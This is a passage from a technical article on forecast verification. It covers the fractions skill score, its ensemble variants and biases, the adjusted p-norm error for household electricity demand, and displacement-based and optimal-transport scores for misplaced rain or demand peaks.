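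### Using several scores

We can also combine a tolerant score with a strict one. Adding the CRPS of the highest demand to the energy score gives a strictly proper score, since the energy score is strictly proper. On an evening when the certain peak is in the wrong slot, the totals are:

| Forecast | CRPS of the highest demand | Energy score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-peak ensemble | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
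| Independent slots | 0.40 | 2.33 | 2.73 |
| Certain peak in the wrong slot | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 1 kW throughout | 3 | 3.46 | 6.46 |
| Zero throughout | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The sum ranks the misplaced peak ahead of both flat forecasts but behind the honest ensemble, so a strictly proper score can prefer a displaced event to no event. But the sum gives the same score to a peak one slot off and a peak two slots off, unless we add a feature that depends on distance, such as the crossing time.

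However, the zero forecast again scores better than the misplaced peak if the energy score has more than about 2.4 times the weight of the other term. Pic and colleagues also caution that summing scores across locations can give more weight to those where the quantity varies on a larger scale. In a sum over households, the homes with the largest peaks would dominate.

A single total score also hides which features a forecast gets right, so they recommend reporting several scores, some strictly proper and some easy to interpret. Their wind study compared two ways of correcting five-day-ahead forecasts from an 11-member ECMWF ensemble over central Europe, with 1,045 forecasts in the test period. Both methods first corrected the distribution at each grid point, then rearranged the values into complete maps. One copied the ordering of the original ensemble members, and the other used the ordering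 in a sample of past weather. The table shows how much each method improved on the uncorrected ensemble.

| Score | Ordering from the ensemble | Ordering from past weather |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each point | 6.64% | 6.64% |
| Energy score, whole map | 3.93% | 3.61% |
| Energy score over patches | 5.77% | 6.01% |
| CRPS of patch means | 4.86% | 5.25% |
| Squared error of the fraction above 5 m/s | 5.88% | 5.88% |
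| Score for local roughness | −18.62% | 9.90% |

The point-wise CRPS and the fraction score are identical for the two methods because they depend only on the marginals. The ordering from the ensemble did better over the whole map, while the ordering from past weather did better over patches. Pic and colleagues conclude that the ensemble ordering represents long-range dependence better and the past-weather ordering represents short-range dependence better. On local roughness, which compares each point with its immediate neighbours, the ensemble ordering was much worse than the uncorrected forecast, although it improved on that forecast by every other measure in the table.

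## How do neighbourhood scores compare rainfall maps?

The fractions skill score (FSS) is probably the most widely used neighbourhood score for rainfall maps. It is based on the fraction of a patch above a threshold, which was also one of the features in the wind study. Roberts and Lean (2008) introduced the score in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*. They worked at the Met Office, the British weather service, when models with a grid spacing of about 1 km were becoming practical, and they wanted to find the smallest area over which such models' rain forecasts have skill.

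Neighbourhood methods use different criteria for a good forecast. *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* (Ebert, 2009) contrasts the FSS with upscaling, which averages both maps onto a coarser grid before comparing them. Upscaling rewards a forecast for getting the average rainfall right, and the FSS for getting the frequency of rain above a threshold right.

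### From two maps to one number

The calculation has four steps. We choose a threshold and turn each map into ones, where the rain reaches it, and zeros. Around every grid point $i$ we draw a square neighbourhood $w$ grid squares wide and work out what fraction of it contains ones. Call this fraction $O_i$ for the observations and $M_i$ for the forecast. We then add up the squared differences between the two fractions over all points, and divide by a reference term:

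$$\mathrm{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(M_i-O_i)^2}{\sum_iM_i^2+\sum_iO_i^2}=\frac{2\sum_iM_iO_i}{\sum_iM_i^2+\sum_iO_i^2}.$$

The reference term is the largest squared difference these fractions could produce, which happens when no neighbourhood contains rain in both maps. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

A map of nine by nine squares has 8 mm of observed rain in the centre square and none elsewhere. The forecast puts the same 8 mm two squares to the east, and the threshold is 5 mm. With neighbourhoods three squares wide, the observed fraction is 1/9 at the nine squares centred on the observed rain, and the forecast fraction is 1/9 at the nine squares centred on the forecast rain. The two groups share three squares, where the fractions agree, and the fractions differ at the other twelve. The fractions skill score (FSS) is therefore 1 − 12/18 = 0.33. With neighbourhoods five squares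 wide, each group has 25 squares and they share 15, so the FSS is 1 − 20/50 = 0.60.

| Neighbourhood width | Squared difference, misplaced cell | Squared difference, dry forecast | FSS, misplaced cell | FSS, dry forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 squares | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 squares | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.60 | 0 |

A dry forecast, with no rain above the threshold, always has an FSS of 0. No forecast can score lower, because fractions are never negative, so the FSS never ranks a misplaced storm below a dry forecast. In neighbourhoods three squares wide, the misplaced cell scores higher than the dry forecast only because of the reference term, since the squared difference alone is still smaller for the dry forecast.

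If both maps are dry, the formula divides zero by zero, so verifiers usually add up the numerators and the denominators separately over many maps before dividing. Lledó and colleagues point out that the score depends on which side of the threshold counts as the event. If we count dry squares instead of wet ones, the misplaced cell scores 0.99 even without a neighbourhood.

### The scale at which a forecast becomes useful

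Roberts and Lean plotted the FSS against the width of the neighbourhood. The score is usually lowest at a single grid square and rises as the neighbourhood grows. The curve ends at 1 if rain covers the same area on the forecast map as on the observed one, and at 0.8 if it covers twice or half as much.

They illustrated this with a band of rain one square wide, forecast 1, 3, 11 or 21 squares from its true position. For a displacement of $d$ squares and a neighbourhood $w$ squares wide, the FSS is zero until $w$ exceeds $d$, then $1-d/w$. It reaches 0.5 when the neighbourhood is twice as wide as the displacement.

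Roberts and Lean called a forecast useful when its score reached $0.5+f/2$, which is close to this value, where $f$ is the fraction of the map on which the event occurred. They thought forecasters should not present a forecast at scales smaller than the neighbourhood width at which it reaches this score. They ran the Met Office model for ten summer days with convective rain, using grids of 12, 4 and 1 km. The 1 km forecasts became useful at neighbourhood widths of about 40 to 70 km, some 10 to 20 km smaller than the 12 km forecasts needed. Their advantage was greatest for heavy, localized rain, and it disappeared at scales below about 10 to 15 km.

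For a misplaced storm of the right size, the reference term is twice the squared difference of a dry forecast. The FSS therefore exceeds 0.5 exactly when the misplaced storm has a smaller squared difference than the dry forecast. In the table, the FSS rises above 0.5 between window widths of three and five. The break-even displacement is half the window width, the same as for the highest demand in overlapping windows.

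In *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023, journal version 2025), Antonio and Aitchison argue that the line $0.5+f/2$, where $f$ is the fraction of the map the event covers, is a poor test of skill. Roberts and Lean described the line as the grid-scale score of a forecast that gives $f$ everywhere. But $0.5+f/2$ comes from using that constant forecast in the numerator and a random pattern of ones and zeros in the denominator. Using the constant forecast in both gives a score of $2f/(1+f)$. For an event covering 1 per cent of the map, that is 0.02 rather than 0.505.

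The line also stays in place while the scores of all forecasts drift upwards. Antonio and Aitchison show this by rewriting the FSS in terms of the average fractions $\mu_o$ and $\mu_f$ in the observations and the forecast, their standard deviations $s_o$ and $s_f$, and the correlation $r$ between the two sets of fractions:

$$\mathrm{FSS}=\frac{2(\mu_o\mu_f+r\,s_os_f)}{\mu_o^2+\mu_f^2+s_o^2+s_f^2}.$$

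Widening the neighbourhood evens out the fractions, so their standard deviations shrink relative to their averages. Any forecast with the right overall frequency then approaches an FSS of 1, however badly it places the rain. When the standard deviations equal the averages, such a forecast has an FSS of 0.5 even if its fractions are uncorrelated with the observed ones.

Antonio and Aitchison therefore compare a forecast with rain scattered at random over the map, with the observed frequency. Its score is

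$$\mathrm{FSS}_{\text{random}}=\frac{2f^2}{2f^2+f(1-f)/w^2+s_o^2}.$$

In the nine-by-nine example, random rain scores 0.11 in neighbourhoods three squares wide and 0.27 in those five squares wide. The misplaced cell scores higher at both widths, 0.33 and 0.60, but its score at three squares is below the old threshold.

They tested the new reference on ECMWF rain forecasts for East Africa, using satellite estimates as observations. Each test covered six hours of rain, and the heaviest tenth of each map counted as the event. For the evening of 15 March 2019, the forecast reached the old line at a width of about 2,000 km, where its correlation with the observations was clearly negative. It beat random rain only below about 200 km. On 1 March the forecast beat random rain at every width but did not reach the old line until about 100 km. On 16 March it did worse than random rain between about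 1,000 and 3,000 km. They conclude that a forecast has ranges of useful scales, rather than a single scale above which it is always useful.

In a fourth case, on 31 May, the forecast crossed the old line at a neighbourhood width of about 1,500 km but never scored better than random rain. Its correlation with the observations was rising at those widths, but its rain was too concentrated. Random rain looks almost uniform when averaged over a wide neighbourhood, so the forecast in effect scored worse than a flat map with the right frequency. This resembles the double penalty, but on a much larger scale than a single storm.

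Antonio and Aitchison recommend keeping the old line for estimating displacement, because $1-d/w$ holds for simple shapes and because estimates made with the line correlated well with the actual displacement of real forecasts.

### Three ways to score an ensemble

With an ensemble, the score depends on when we average over the members. If the nine-by-nine example had a second member, with its 8 mm two squares west of the centre, the real storm would lie halfway between the two forecast storms. We could then score each member and average the scores, average the rain amounts and score the resulting map, or turn each member into ones and zeros and pool them into one set of fractions. The score from the pooled fractions is now usually called the probabilistic FSS, or pFSS.

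| Version | Width of 3 squares | Width of 5 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' scores | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Pooled fractions (pFSS) | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble mean, threshold 5 mm | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble mean, threshold 3 mm | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The ensemble mean has 4 mm in each of two squares. At a threshold of 5 mm it has no wet squares, and at 3 mm it has twice as many as any member. *Spatial-temporal fractions verification for high-resolution ensemble forecasts* (Duc, Saito and Seko, 2013) reports the same distortions for an ensemble of 11 members, each a copy of the one-square rain band displaced by between 6 and 16 squares. The ensemble mean is a band 11 squares wide, and its FSS stayed below 0.2 at every scale, while the pooled score approached 1.

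Duc and colleagues also verified two real 11-member ensembles with 15 forecasts of hourly rain over central Japan in the summer of 2010. At 20 mm an hour, the ensemble mean scored worse than the members because averaging had removed the heavy rain. At 0.2 mm an hour, it scored better than all of them because the members had too little light rain and averaging spread it over a larger area. They therefore advise against using the fractions skill score of the ensemble mean.

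Averaging the members' scores gives no credit for a good range of possibilities. After a larger ensemble had not improved their score, Wolfgruber, Necker and colleagues tested the effect of ensemble size in *The Fractions Skill Score (FSS) for ensemble verification* (2024). They used 1,000-member rain forecasts for Germany, on a 3 km grid, for five days of severe weather in 2016. Forty members served in turn as the truth, and they scored ensembles of various sizes drawn from the other 960. The average of the members' scores hardly changed with ensemble size, and neither did a fourth version, which adds up the numerators and denominators over the members before dividing. Only the pFSS improved steadily as the ensemble grew. The journal paper from this work, *The fractions skill score for ensemble forecast verification* (2024), concludes that the pFSS is the only well-behaved version of the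 four.

The pFSS can be perfect even when every member is wrong, because errors in different members can cancel. Duc and colleagues give an example in which the event occurs in 10 of the 100 squares of a neighbourhood. One member forecasts it in 14 squares and the other in 6, so the pooled fraction is exactly right and the score is perfect. Like the CRPS, the pFSS uses only the marginal distributions, so shuffling the values at each grid point among the members would not change it.

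Researchers still use several versions of the fractions skill score, so their results are not directly comparable. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) uses the pFSS. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) averages the members' scores because the result does not depend on ensemble size, which is reasonable for judging single maps from ensembles of different sizes. *RainAtlas* (2026), a rainfall dataset, computes the fractions for generative models from the ensemble mean. *RainFlow* (2026), which estimates rain from satellite images, reports the score of one member, the average over members and the pFSS.

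### Too much rain can improve the FSS

A forecaster can raise the FSS by forecasting too much rain. In the nine-by-nine example, with neighbourhoods five squares wide, a forecast with the right amount of rain, 8 mm, two squares east or west of the real storm has an FSS of 0.60. A forecast with 8 mm in both places has twice as much rain as really fell, but its FSS is 0.71.

Antonio worked out when this happens in the 2026 analysis of the FSS. Let $R_\mu$ be the frequency of the event in the forecast divided by its observed frequency, $R_\sigma$ the standard deviation of the forecast fractions divided by that of the observed ones, and $C=s_o/\mu_o$. The decomposition then becomes

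$$\mathrm{FSS}=\frac{2(R_\mu+R_\sigma C^2r)}{1+R_\mu^2+C^2(1+R_\sigma^2)}.$$

The quantity $C$ measures how patchy the observed fractions are. For an event covering 1 per cent of the map it is about 10 at a single grid square, and it falls as the neighbourhood widens. Antonio changed one kind of error at a time, kept everything else fixed, and looked for the value that gives the highest score. For a score that rewards realism, both ratios should be best at 1. For the frequency, the best value is instead

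$$R_\mu=\sqrt{1+C^2(1+R_\sigma^2)+R_\sigma^2C^4r^2}-R_\sigma C^2r.$$

The frequency bias that maximises the FSS equals 1 for a forecast with perfect correlation and the right variation, and approaches 1 in very wide neighbourhoods. Otherwise it is generally higher. With $R_\sigma=1$, $C=1$ and a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast has 30 per cent too many wet squares, which raises the FSS from 0.75 to 0.77. With no correlation, it has 73 per cent too many, which raises the FSS from 0.50 to 0.58. Antonio found FSS gains above 0.05 only at correlations below about 0.5, with the largest gains at intermediate neighbourhood sizes.

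The cause is the reference term, which grows with the amount of rain in the forecast. For the same reason, the pFSS is not a proper score. In the household example, with a threshold of 2 kW and neighbourhoods of a single slot, the honest forecast of a 25 per cent chance in every slot has a pFSS of 0.40. Forecasting a 50 per cent chance in every slot raises it to 0.50. The squared difference alone, which is proper, gives the honest forecast the better score.

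Antonio's remedy is a percentile threshold, which Roberts and Lean had already used and other researchers had recommended. The event becomes, for example, the wettest 5 per cent of squares on each map instead of 5 mm of rain. Both maps then have the same number of events, so forecasting more rain brings no benefit. Even with percentile thresholds, a difference in frequency can remain if the area outside the map is filled with zeros, as Roberts and Lean did. Antonio and Aitchison remove this difference by mirroring the map at its edges.

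With percentile thresholds, the fractions skill score (FSS) no longer measures rainfall amounts. If a model halves all its rainfall, the wettest 5 per cent of squares stay the same and so does the FSS. A forecast with no extreme rainfall can therefore score well as long as its heaviest rain is in the right area. Percentiles also can't be used for yes-or-no events, which have no amounts to rank.

### Smooth forecasts still have an advantage

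For such events Antonio recommends the Brier divergence skill score, or BDnSS, which Stein and Stoop introduced in 2024. It compares the same neighbourhood fractions but divides by the error of an independent reference forecast, such as the usual climate:

$$\mathrm{BDnSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(M_i-O_i)^2}{\sum_i(K_i-O_i)^2},$$

where $K_i$ is the reference forecast's fraction. Because the forecaster can't influence the denominator, the BDnSS is best when the frequency is right. But the numerator is a squared error, so by the earlier result for squared error the BDnSS is highest when $R_\sigma=r$.

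The FSS also tends to favour smooth forecasts, but less strongly. For a positive correlation, its best value is

$$R_\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{R_\mu^2+C^2r^2(1+R_\mu^2+C^2)}-R_\mu}{C^2r}.$$

In small neighbourhoods, where $C$ is large, this approaches 1, so the FSS favours realistic variation. In large neighbourhoods, where $C$ is close to zero, it approaches $r$ if the frequency is right, and the FSS behaves like the BDnSS. If the correlation is negative, both scores favour a uniform map. If the correlation is close to 1 and the frequency is wrong, the FSS instead favours too much variation.

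Antonio estimates that, at a correlation of 0.5, smoothing can raise the BDnSS by about 0.1 and the FSS by at most about 0.01. The formulas give larger gains of 0.125 for the BDnSS, if the reference is a realistic but uncorrelated forecast, and up to 0.026 for the FSS. The table shows the FSS for a forecast with the right frequency. Its last column gives the correlation above which a forecast with realistic variation beats a flat forecast, which has the same fraction everywhere.

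| $C$ | Best $R_\sigma$ at $r=0.5$ | Gain from smoothing at $r=0.5$ | Correlation needed to beat a flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.019 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.026 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.024 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

The values in the last column equal $1/(2+C^2)$, which follows from the formula for the FSS. For the BDnSS, as for ordinary squared error, they would be 0.5 in every row. The FSS therefore mitigates the double penalty in two ways. Neighbourhoods raise the correlation of a slightly misplaced forecast, and the reference term lowers the correlation the forecast needs, though only slightly in wide neighbourhoods.

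The raw gains from smoothing make the FSS look more resistant than it is. In wide neighbourhoods, every forecast with the right frequency scores close to 1, so all differences are small. A fairer measure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that smoothing removes. For the BDnSS, this share is 25 per cent at a correlation of 0.5. For the FSS, it is 2 per cent at $C=2$, 13 per cent at $C=0.8$ and 19 per cent at $C=0.5$.

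Model developers have probably met this effect in practice. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022), which describes a model that adds fine detail to coarse rain forecasts, reports that small-scale noise could inflate the FSS of individual members at intermediate scales. Noise breaks up clumps of rain, so the neighbourhood fractions vary less, and the largest gains in the table are at intermediate values of $C$. The pooled version of the score did not seem to be affected.

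Antonio's method is limited because frequency, variation and correlation rarely change one at a time in real forecasts. Some combinations of the three are impossible, and a few produce a negative FSS. The analysis therefore shows which changes would improve each score, but real models may not be able to achieve the full improvement.

Other scores avoid the pull towards smoothness by giving correlation, average and variation separate terms. One example is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which hydrologists use for river flow:

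$$\mathrm{KGE}=1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(R_\mu-1)^2+(R_\sigma-1)^2}.$$

A forecast with the right frequency and a correlation of 0.5 scores 0.5 if its variation is realistic and 0.29 if that variation is halved. Antonio notes that such scores are harder to interpret than the FSS and that weather forecasters have hardly explored them.

### What weather services do with it

ECMWF began testing the FSS when it was preparing to move to finer grids. Lledó and colleagues applied it to daily rainfall over Europe from the 9 km global model, for lead times of up to ten days. They treated an FSS of 0.5 as a rough lower limit for usefulness, but warned that biased forecasts may be useful below it. At a threshold of 1 mm, the December 2019 forecasts were useful at nearly all scales and lead times, while the June forecasts lost their skill after eight or nine days, even at scales of 100 to 200 km. At 20 mm, the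 forecasts had some skill in winter, but only at large scales and short lead times, and little in summer. Scores generally improved substantially when the neighbourhood was enlarged from a single grid square to three by three.

They also compared 9 km and 4.5 km forecasts of the clouds of Storm Ciara in February 2020, using percentile thresholds because the simulated satellite images had a known bias. In the cold air behind the front, where the clouds were small, the two forecasts scored equally at the grid scale and the finer one scored better over larger neighbourhoods. At the front itself, the coarser forecast scored better at every scale because the finer one made the front too wide. A point-wise score could not have distinguished this error from the harmless displacement of small clouds.

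ECMWF planned to include the FSS or similar scores in future evaluations of its single and ensemble forecasts. It also still uses point-wise scores. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (ECMWF, 2025), which describes a new version of the forecasting system, compares the system's rainfall with European radar using root mean square error and spatial correlation. Correlation is a useful check because damping the rain does not improve it. A 2026 ECMWF presentation uses the CRPS for ensemble rainfall. The new version was slightly worse overall because it had more light rain, but better for falls above 10 mm a day.

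Some services and researchers use other neighbourhood methods or adapt the FSS. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, co-written at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, found that whether a machine-learned or a conventional model ranked higher depended on the neighbourhood size. In *Balancing accuracy versus precision*, Dunn-Sigouin, Kolstad and colleagues (2025) adapted the FSS to ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for several weeks ahead, to show how much spatial detail a user must give up for a more accurate forecast.

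Developers of machine-learned weather models have also adopted it. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) scores a 6 km model over the United States in boxes 54 km wide, with both fixed and percentile thresholds. It calculates the percentiles from wet squares only. Most of the map is dry at any time, so a percentile of all squares could easily be 0 mm. Every square would then reach the threshold, and every forecast would score close to 1.

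## Can a score shift the forecast into place before judging it?

Neighbourhood scores allow for a small displacement because they don't depend on where in the neighbourhood the rain fell. Other scores allow for it by shifting the forecast towards the outcome and then measuring the remaining difference. If a household's peak comes half an hour later than forecast, such a score shifts the forecast peak half an hour later, then compares its height with that of the actual peak.

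### The adjusted p-norm error

Haben and colleagues designed their 2014 error measure for household demand in this way. The adjusted p-norm error is the smallest p-norm error obtainable by reordering the forecast values when no value may move by more than $w$ time steps. With forecast $f$ and actual demand $x$,

$$E_p^{w}=\min_{P}\lVert Pf-x\rVert_p ,$$

where $P$ stands for any reordering that respects the limit. If $w=0$, nothing can move and the result is the ordinary p-norm. Each value keeps its size when it moves, and the method never splits a value or merges two.

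A day of 48 half-hours has too many reorderings to try one by one, but the Hungarian method, an algorithm from the 1950s, quickly finds the exact optimum. It solves an assignment problem, matching each forecast value to a different slot so that the total error is as small as possible. Moving forecast value $i$ to slot $j$ adds $|f_i-x_j|^p$ to the total, and a move beyond the limit adds a penalty so large that the best solution avoids it.

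Haben and colleagues tried the measure on their four forecasts of a single peak in a series of 20 points, with $p=4$. Under the ordinary error, the flat forecast had scored better than the one whose peak was displaced by a few steps.

| Forecast | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-timed peak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Peak displaced by a few steps | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
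| Peak displaced much further | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat line at the average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With a limit of one step, the slightly displaced peak already scores better than the flat line, and with a limit of three steps it scores as well as the well-timed peak. The peak displaced much further gains nothing, so the score distinguishes a near miss from a far one. The flat line also gains nothing, because all its values are equal.

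The adjusted error is not a true distance, because the error between two evenings can exceed the sum of their errors against a third. For the household with one 4 kW peak in four slots and $w=1$, the error is zero between evenings with the peak in the first and second slots, and also between evenings with the peak in the second and third slots. But between evenings with the peak in the first and third slots, the total absolute error is 8, the full double penalty.

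### The limit in real homes

For their 600 British homes, Haben and colleagues set $w=3$, or an hour and a half. With this setting, the average with aligned peaks beat the flat line in a further 208 homes. The adjustment had much less effect on the ranking of the two realistic forecasts. The copy of the previous week beat the aligned average in 30 homes by the ordinary error and in 46 by the adjusted one. The comparison somewhat favours the aligned average, because Haben and colleagues built that forecast with the same restricted reordering and fourth power that they used to judge it.

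They called the choice of $w$ largely subjective. If $w$ is too small, the double penalty remains and a network planner may wrongly reject a battery as useless. If it is too large, very inaccurate forecasts get small errors. They suggested choosing the $w$ that gives the greatest reduction in peak demand when a battery follows the forecast, but left that calculation for later work. They also argued that forecasting a peak too late should be penalized more than forecasting it too early, since the battery must be charged before the peak arrives, but the published measure penalizes both equally.

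They also varied the limit for the three homes they studied closely. In the two less regular homes, the aligned average beat the flat line once $w$ reached 1. The copy of the previous week did so only when $w$ reached 4, a shift of two hours, so it still lost to the flat line at the chosen limit of 3.

Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) still used the measure in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting*, which compared 12 neural networks on more than 300 British and German homes. They kept $p=4$ but set $w=1$ because their data were hourly. The networks' lead over a simple average of past demand at the same hour was smallest on this score. For the Lower Saxony homes, the best network's mean absolute error was 14 per cent lower than the simple average's, but its adjusted error was only 5 per cent lower.

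Their results also include a flat line, which repeats the last observed value throughout the forecast period. On 20 British homes, it beat only two of the 12 networks on mean squared error but six on adjusted error, so the adjustment improved its ranking. This is probably because most networks produce smooth forecasts, which have few peaks for the adjustment to move, and the fourth power heavily penalizes the peaks they miss.

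McClone, Botman and colleagues (2024), in *Short-Term Deterministic Forecasting of Individual Household Electricity Consumption Using the Hungarian Algorithm*, used the same matching to make forecasts instead of scoring them. To predict a home's next day, they searched data from 100 Irish homes for weeks that resembled its past week, and averaged the days that followed them. Allowing values to shift by up to two hours in this search lowered the root mean square error from 0.695 to 0.664 when they averaged 50 such days. The forecast peaks still got lower as they averaged more days, and copying the previous day gave the lowest mean absolute error of all.

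### Stretching time instead of reordering it

Dynamic time warping, which became popular through speech recognition, also aligns two series before comparing them. It keeps the values in order but can stretch either series by repeating values, so one point in the forecast may match several in the outcome. The score is the smallest sum of differences that any such alignment gives. Developers also train neural networks on smoothed versions of this score. Move-split-merge, a more recent variant, adds a fixed penalty for each value that it duplicates or deletes.

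Haben and colleagues rejected both for household demand, for two reasons that small examples show. Suppose someone usually runs a 2 kW appliance at six and a 4 kW appliance at seven, but one evening swaps them. With half-hourly data and $w=2$, the adjusted absolute error is zero. Time warping cannot swap the two peaks, so its error is 4. A score for household demand should arguably not penalize such a swap, because people don't do chores in a fixed order.

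The opposite problem arises when the forecast repeats a peak. Suppose the four slots of the household evening have an empty slot before and after them, and the forecast is 4 kW in all four. Time warping matches all four forecast values to the single real peak, whichever slot it is in, and gives an error of zero, although the forecast contains four times the real energy. The adjusted absolute error is 12, because three of the forecast peaks have nothing to match.

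Time warping can also help to produce a forecast, even when the score is a conventional error. For example, *Shape-Based Approach to Household Load Curve Clustering and Prediction* (2017) predicts the next day's load curve with a time-warping procedure but measures the error with an ordinary norm of the differences.

### A guess can score perfectly

Suppose the forecaster in the household example has no idea of the timing. With $w=3$, any value can move to any slot, so a forecast of 4 kW in any one slot has zero error every evening. The table gives the average total absolute error for each limit.

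| Forecast | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kW in the second slot | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 kW in the first slot | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 kW throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A forecaster who has worked out exactly when the occupant comes home also gets zero at $w=3$, so knowing the timing doesn't improve the score. Stating uncertainty honestly doesn't help either, because the score can't evaluate a forecast of "25 per cent in each slot". Taking the mean to turn it into a point forecast gives 1 kW throughout, the worst forecast in the table.

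A smaller limit weakens this effect but also creates an incentive to misplace the peak on purpose. With $w=1$, a guess in the second slot covers three of the four slots, and a guess in the first covers two. Suppose the peak has a 40 per cent chance of falling in the first slot, no chance of falling in the second, and a 30 per cent chance of falling in each of the third and fourth. Naming the first slot, the most likely one, gives an average error of 4.8. Naming the second, where the peak never falls, gives 2.4, the lowest of any single-slot forecast.

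The adjusted error can reward a forecaster for naming a time that they know to be wrong. This is harmless if the user cannot tell an error of one slot from no error. But the CRPS of the evening's highest demand, which also ignores timing, never rewards misreporting on average.

### Reporting the shift separately

Haben and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and recommended reporting how far the values moved. In their example with 20 points, the slightly displaced peak and the well-timed one tie at $w=3$, but the average displacement is 0.6 steps for the displaced peak and zero for the well-timed one. For real homes they weighted each displacement $d_i$ by the fourth power of the forecast value, so that the measure mainly reflects the peaks:

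$$\hat D=\frac{\sum_i f_i^4d_i}{\sum_i f_i^4}.$$

Haben and colleagues compared this with the displacement expected if every permitted shift were equally likely. In the home with regular peaks, the displacement stayed small for all limits, rising slightly only above $w=15$, when morning peaks began to match afternoon ones. In the other two homes, it was close to the value expected from random shifts for all limits below 10, so the matching mostly paired unrelated irregular demand. They reported displacements for only these three homes, so it is unclear in how many of the 208 homes the aligned average forecast the peaks at nearly the right time.

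In the household example with $w=3$, a guess in the second slot has an average displacement of one slot, a guess in the first slot averages 1.5, and a forecaster who knows the time has zero. Measuring displacement restores the reward for knowing the timing. Displacement alone cannot rank forecasts, because a zero forecast has no peak to move. Someone has to decide how many kilowatts of error should count the same as an hour of displacement.

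Weather forecasters have long reported displacement and intensity separately. Hoffman's 1995 method uses a smooth distortion of the whole map to split the error into displacement, amplitude and a residual. Haben and colleagues considered smooth distortions unsuitable for household demand, where one peak may come early and the next late. Object-based methods divide the forecast and observed maps into separate rain areas and compare the properties of matching areas, such as position and size. The best known is MODE, the Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation.

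The structure-amplitude-location score, or SAL, which Wernli and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares the rain areas in a region without matching them one by one. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), which adds kilometre-scale detail to global AI rainfall forecasts for Switzerland, uses it. If $R_F$ and $R_O$ are the average forecast and observed rain over the region, the amplitude component is

$$A=\frac{R_F-R_O}{\tfrac12(R_F+R_O)},$$

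which runs from −2 for a dry forecast to 2 for a false alarm on a dry day. The location component depends mainly on the distance between the centres of mass of the forecast and observed rain, as a share of the largest distance in the region. The structure component is positive if the forecast rain areas are too large or too flat, and negative if they are too small or too peaked. All three are zero for a perfect forecast.

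SAL separates the household forecasts well. If the real peak is in the third slot, a forecast peak in the second has amplitude and structure errors of zero and a location error of 0.33. The flat 1 kW forecast has the right total and a smaller location error, 0.17, because its centre of mass lies in the middle of the evening. Its structure error is 1.2 because it is too flat. The zero forecast has an amplitude error of −2, and its other two components are undefined because it is zero everywhere.

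### Charging for the shift

The alternative is to penalize movement and add that penalty to the error that remains. Keil and Craig (2007), in *A displacement-based error measure applied in a regional ensemble forecasting system*, argued that a direct measure of displacement is likely to be more valuable than traditional measures when a weather system is in the wrong place or arrives at the wrong time. Their method calculates the displacement that best matches forecast images of cloud or rain to observed ones. Their 2009 version, the displacement and amplitude score, adds the average displacement, as a share of the maximum search distance, to the remaining difference in intensity, as a share of a typical observed intensity. A misplaced storm is therefore penalized less than a missing one as long as it lies within the search distance.

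Optimal transport applies the same idea to every drop of rain. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 as one of moving earth with the least effort. In forecast verification, the score is the least total effort needed to rearrange the forecast rain into the observed rain. The original problem requires both maps to have the same total, which is rare with real forecasts. Scaling the maps to match would hide any overall excess or shortage of rain in the forecast.

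*Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification* (Francis, Cotter and Mittermaier, 2024) therefore uses a version of optimal transport that can leave rain unmatched for a penalty. The user sets a distance $R$, called the reach. Moving one unit of rain by a distance $d$ adds a penalty of $d^2/R^2$. In the simplest version, known as total variation, each unmatched unit adds a penalty of 1 on the map where it occurs. (This leaves out a smoothing term that makes the calculation feasible.) A displaced copy of an event then gets a penalty per unit of $d^2/R^2$ or 2, whichever is smaller, because the method can also treat the event as a miss and a false alarm. An empty forecast gets a penalty of 1 per unit, so the displaced forecast scores better than the empty one exactly when the displacement is smaller than the reach.

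A smoother version replaces total variation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how two distributions differ. The penalty for the displaced event is then $2(1-e^{-d^2/2R^2})$ per unit, which is lower than the penalty for the empty forecast up to a distance $d$ of about 1.18 times the reach $R$. In the table, the reach is two slots of the household evening.

| Score | Right slot | One slot off | Two slots off | Three slots off | Zero forecast |
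|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute error | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Adjusted absolute error, $w=1$ | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Adjusted absolute error, $w=3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Transport, total variation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Transport, Kullback–Leibler | 0 | 0.94 | 3.15 | 5.40 | 4 |

The transport scores rise with distance, whereas the adjusted error jumps from zero to the full double penalty. A forecaster who always picks the second slot gets an average score of 1.5 under total variation, which is no longer perfect but still better than the zero forecast's score.

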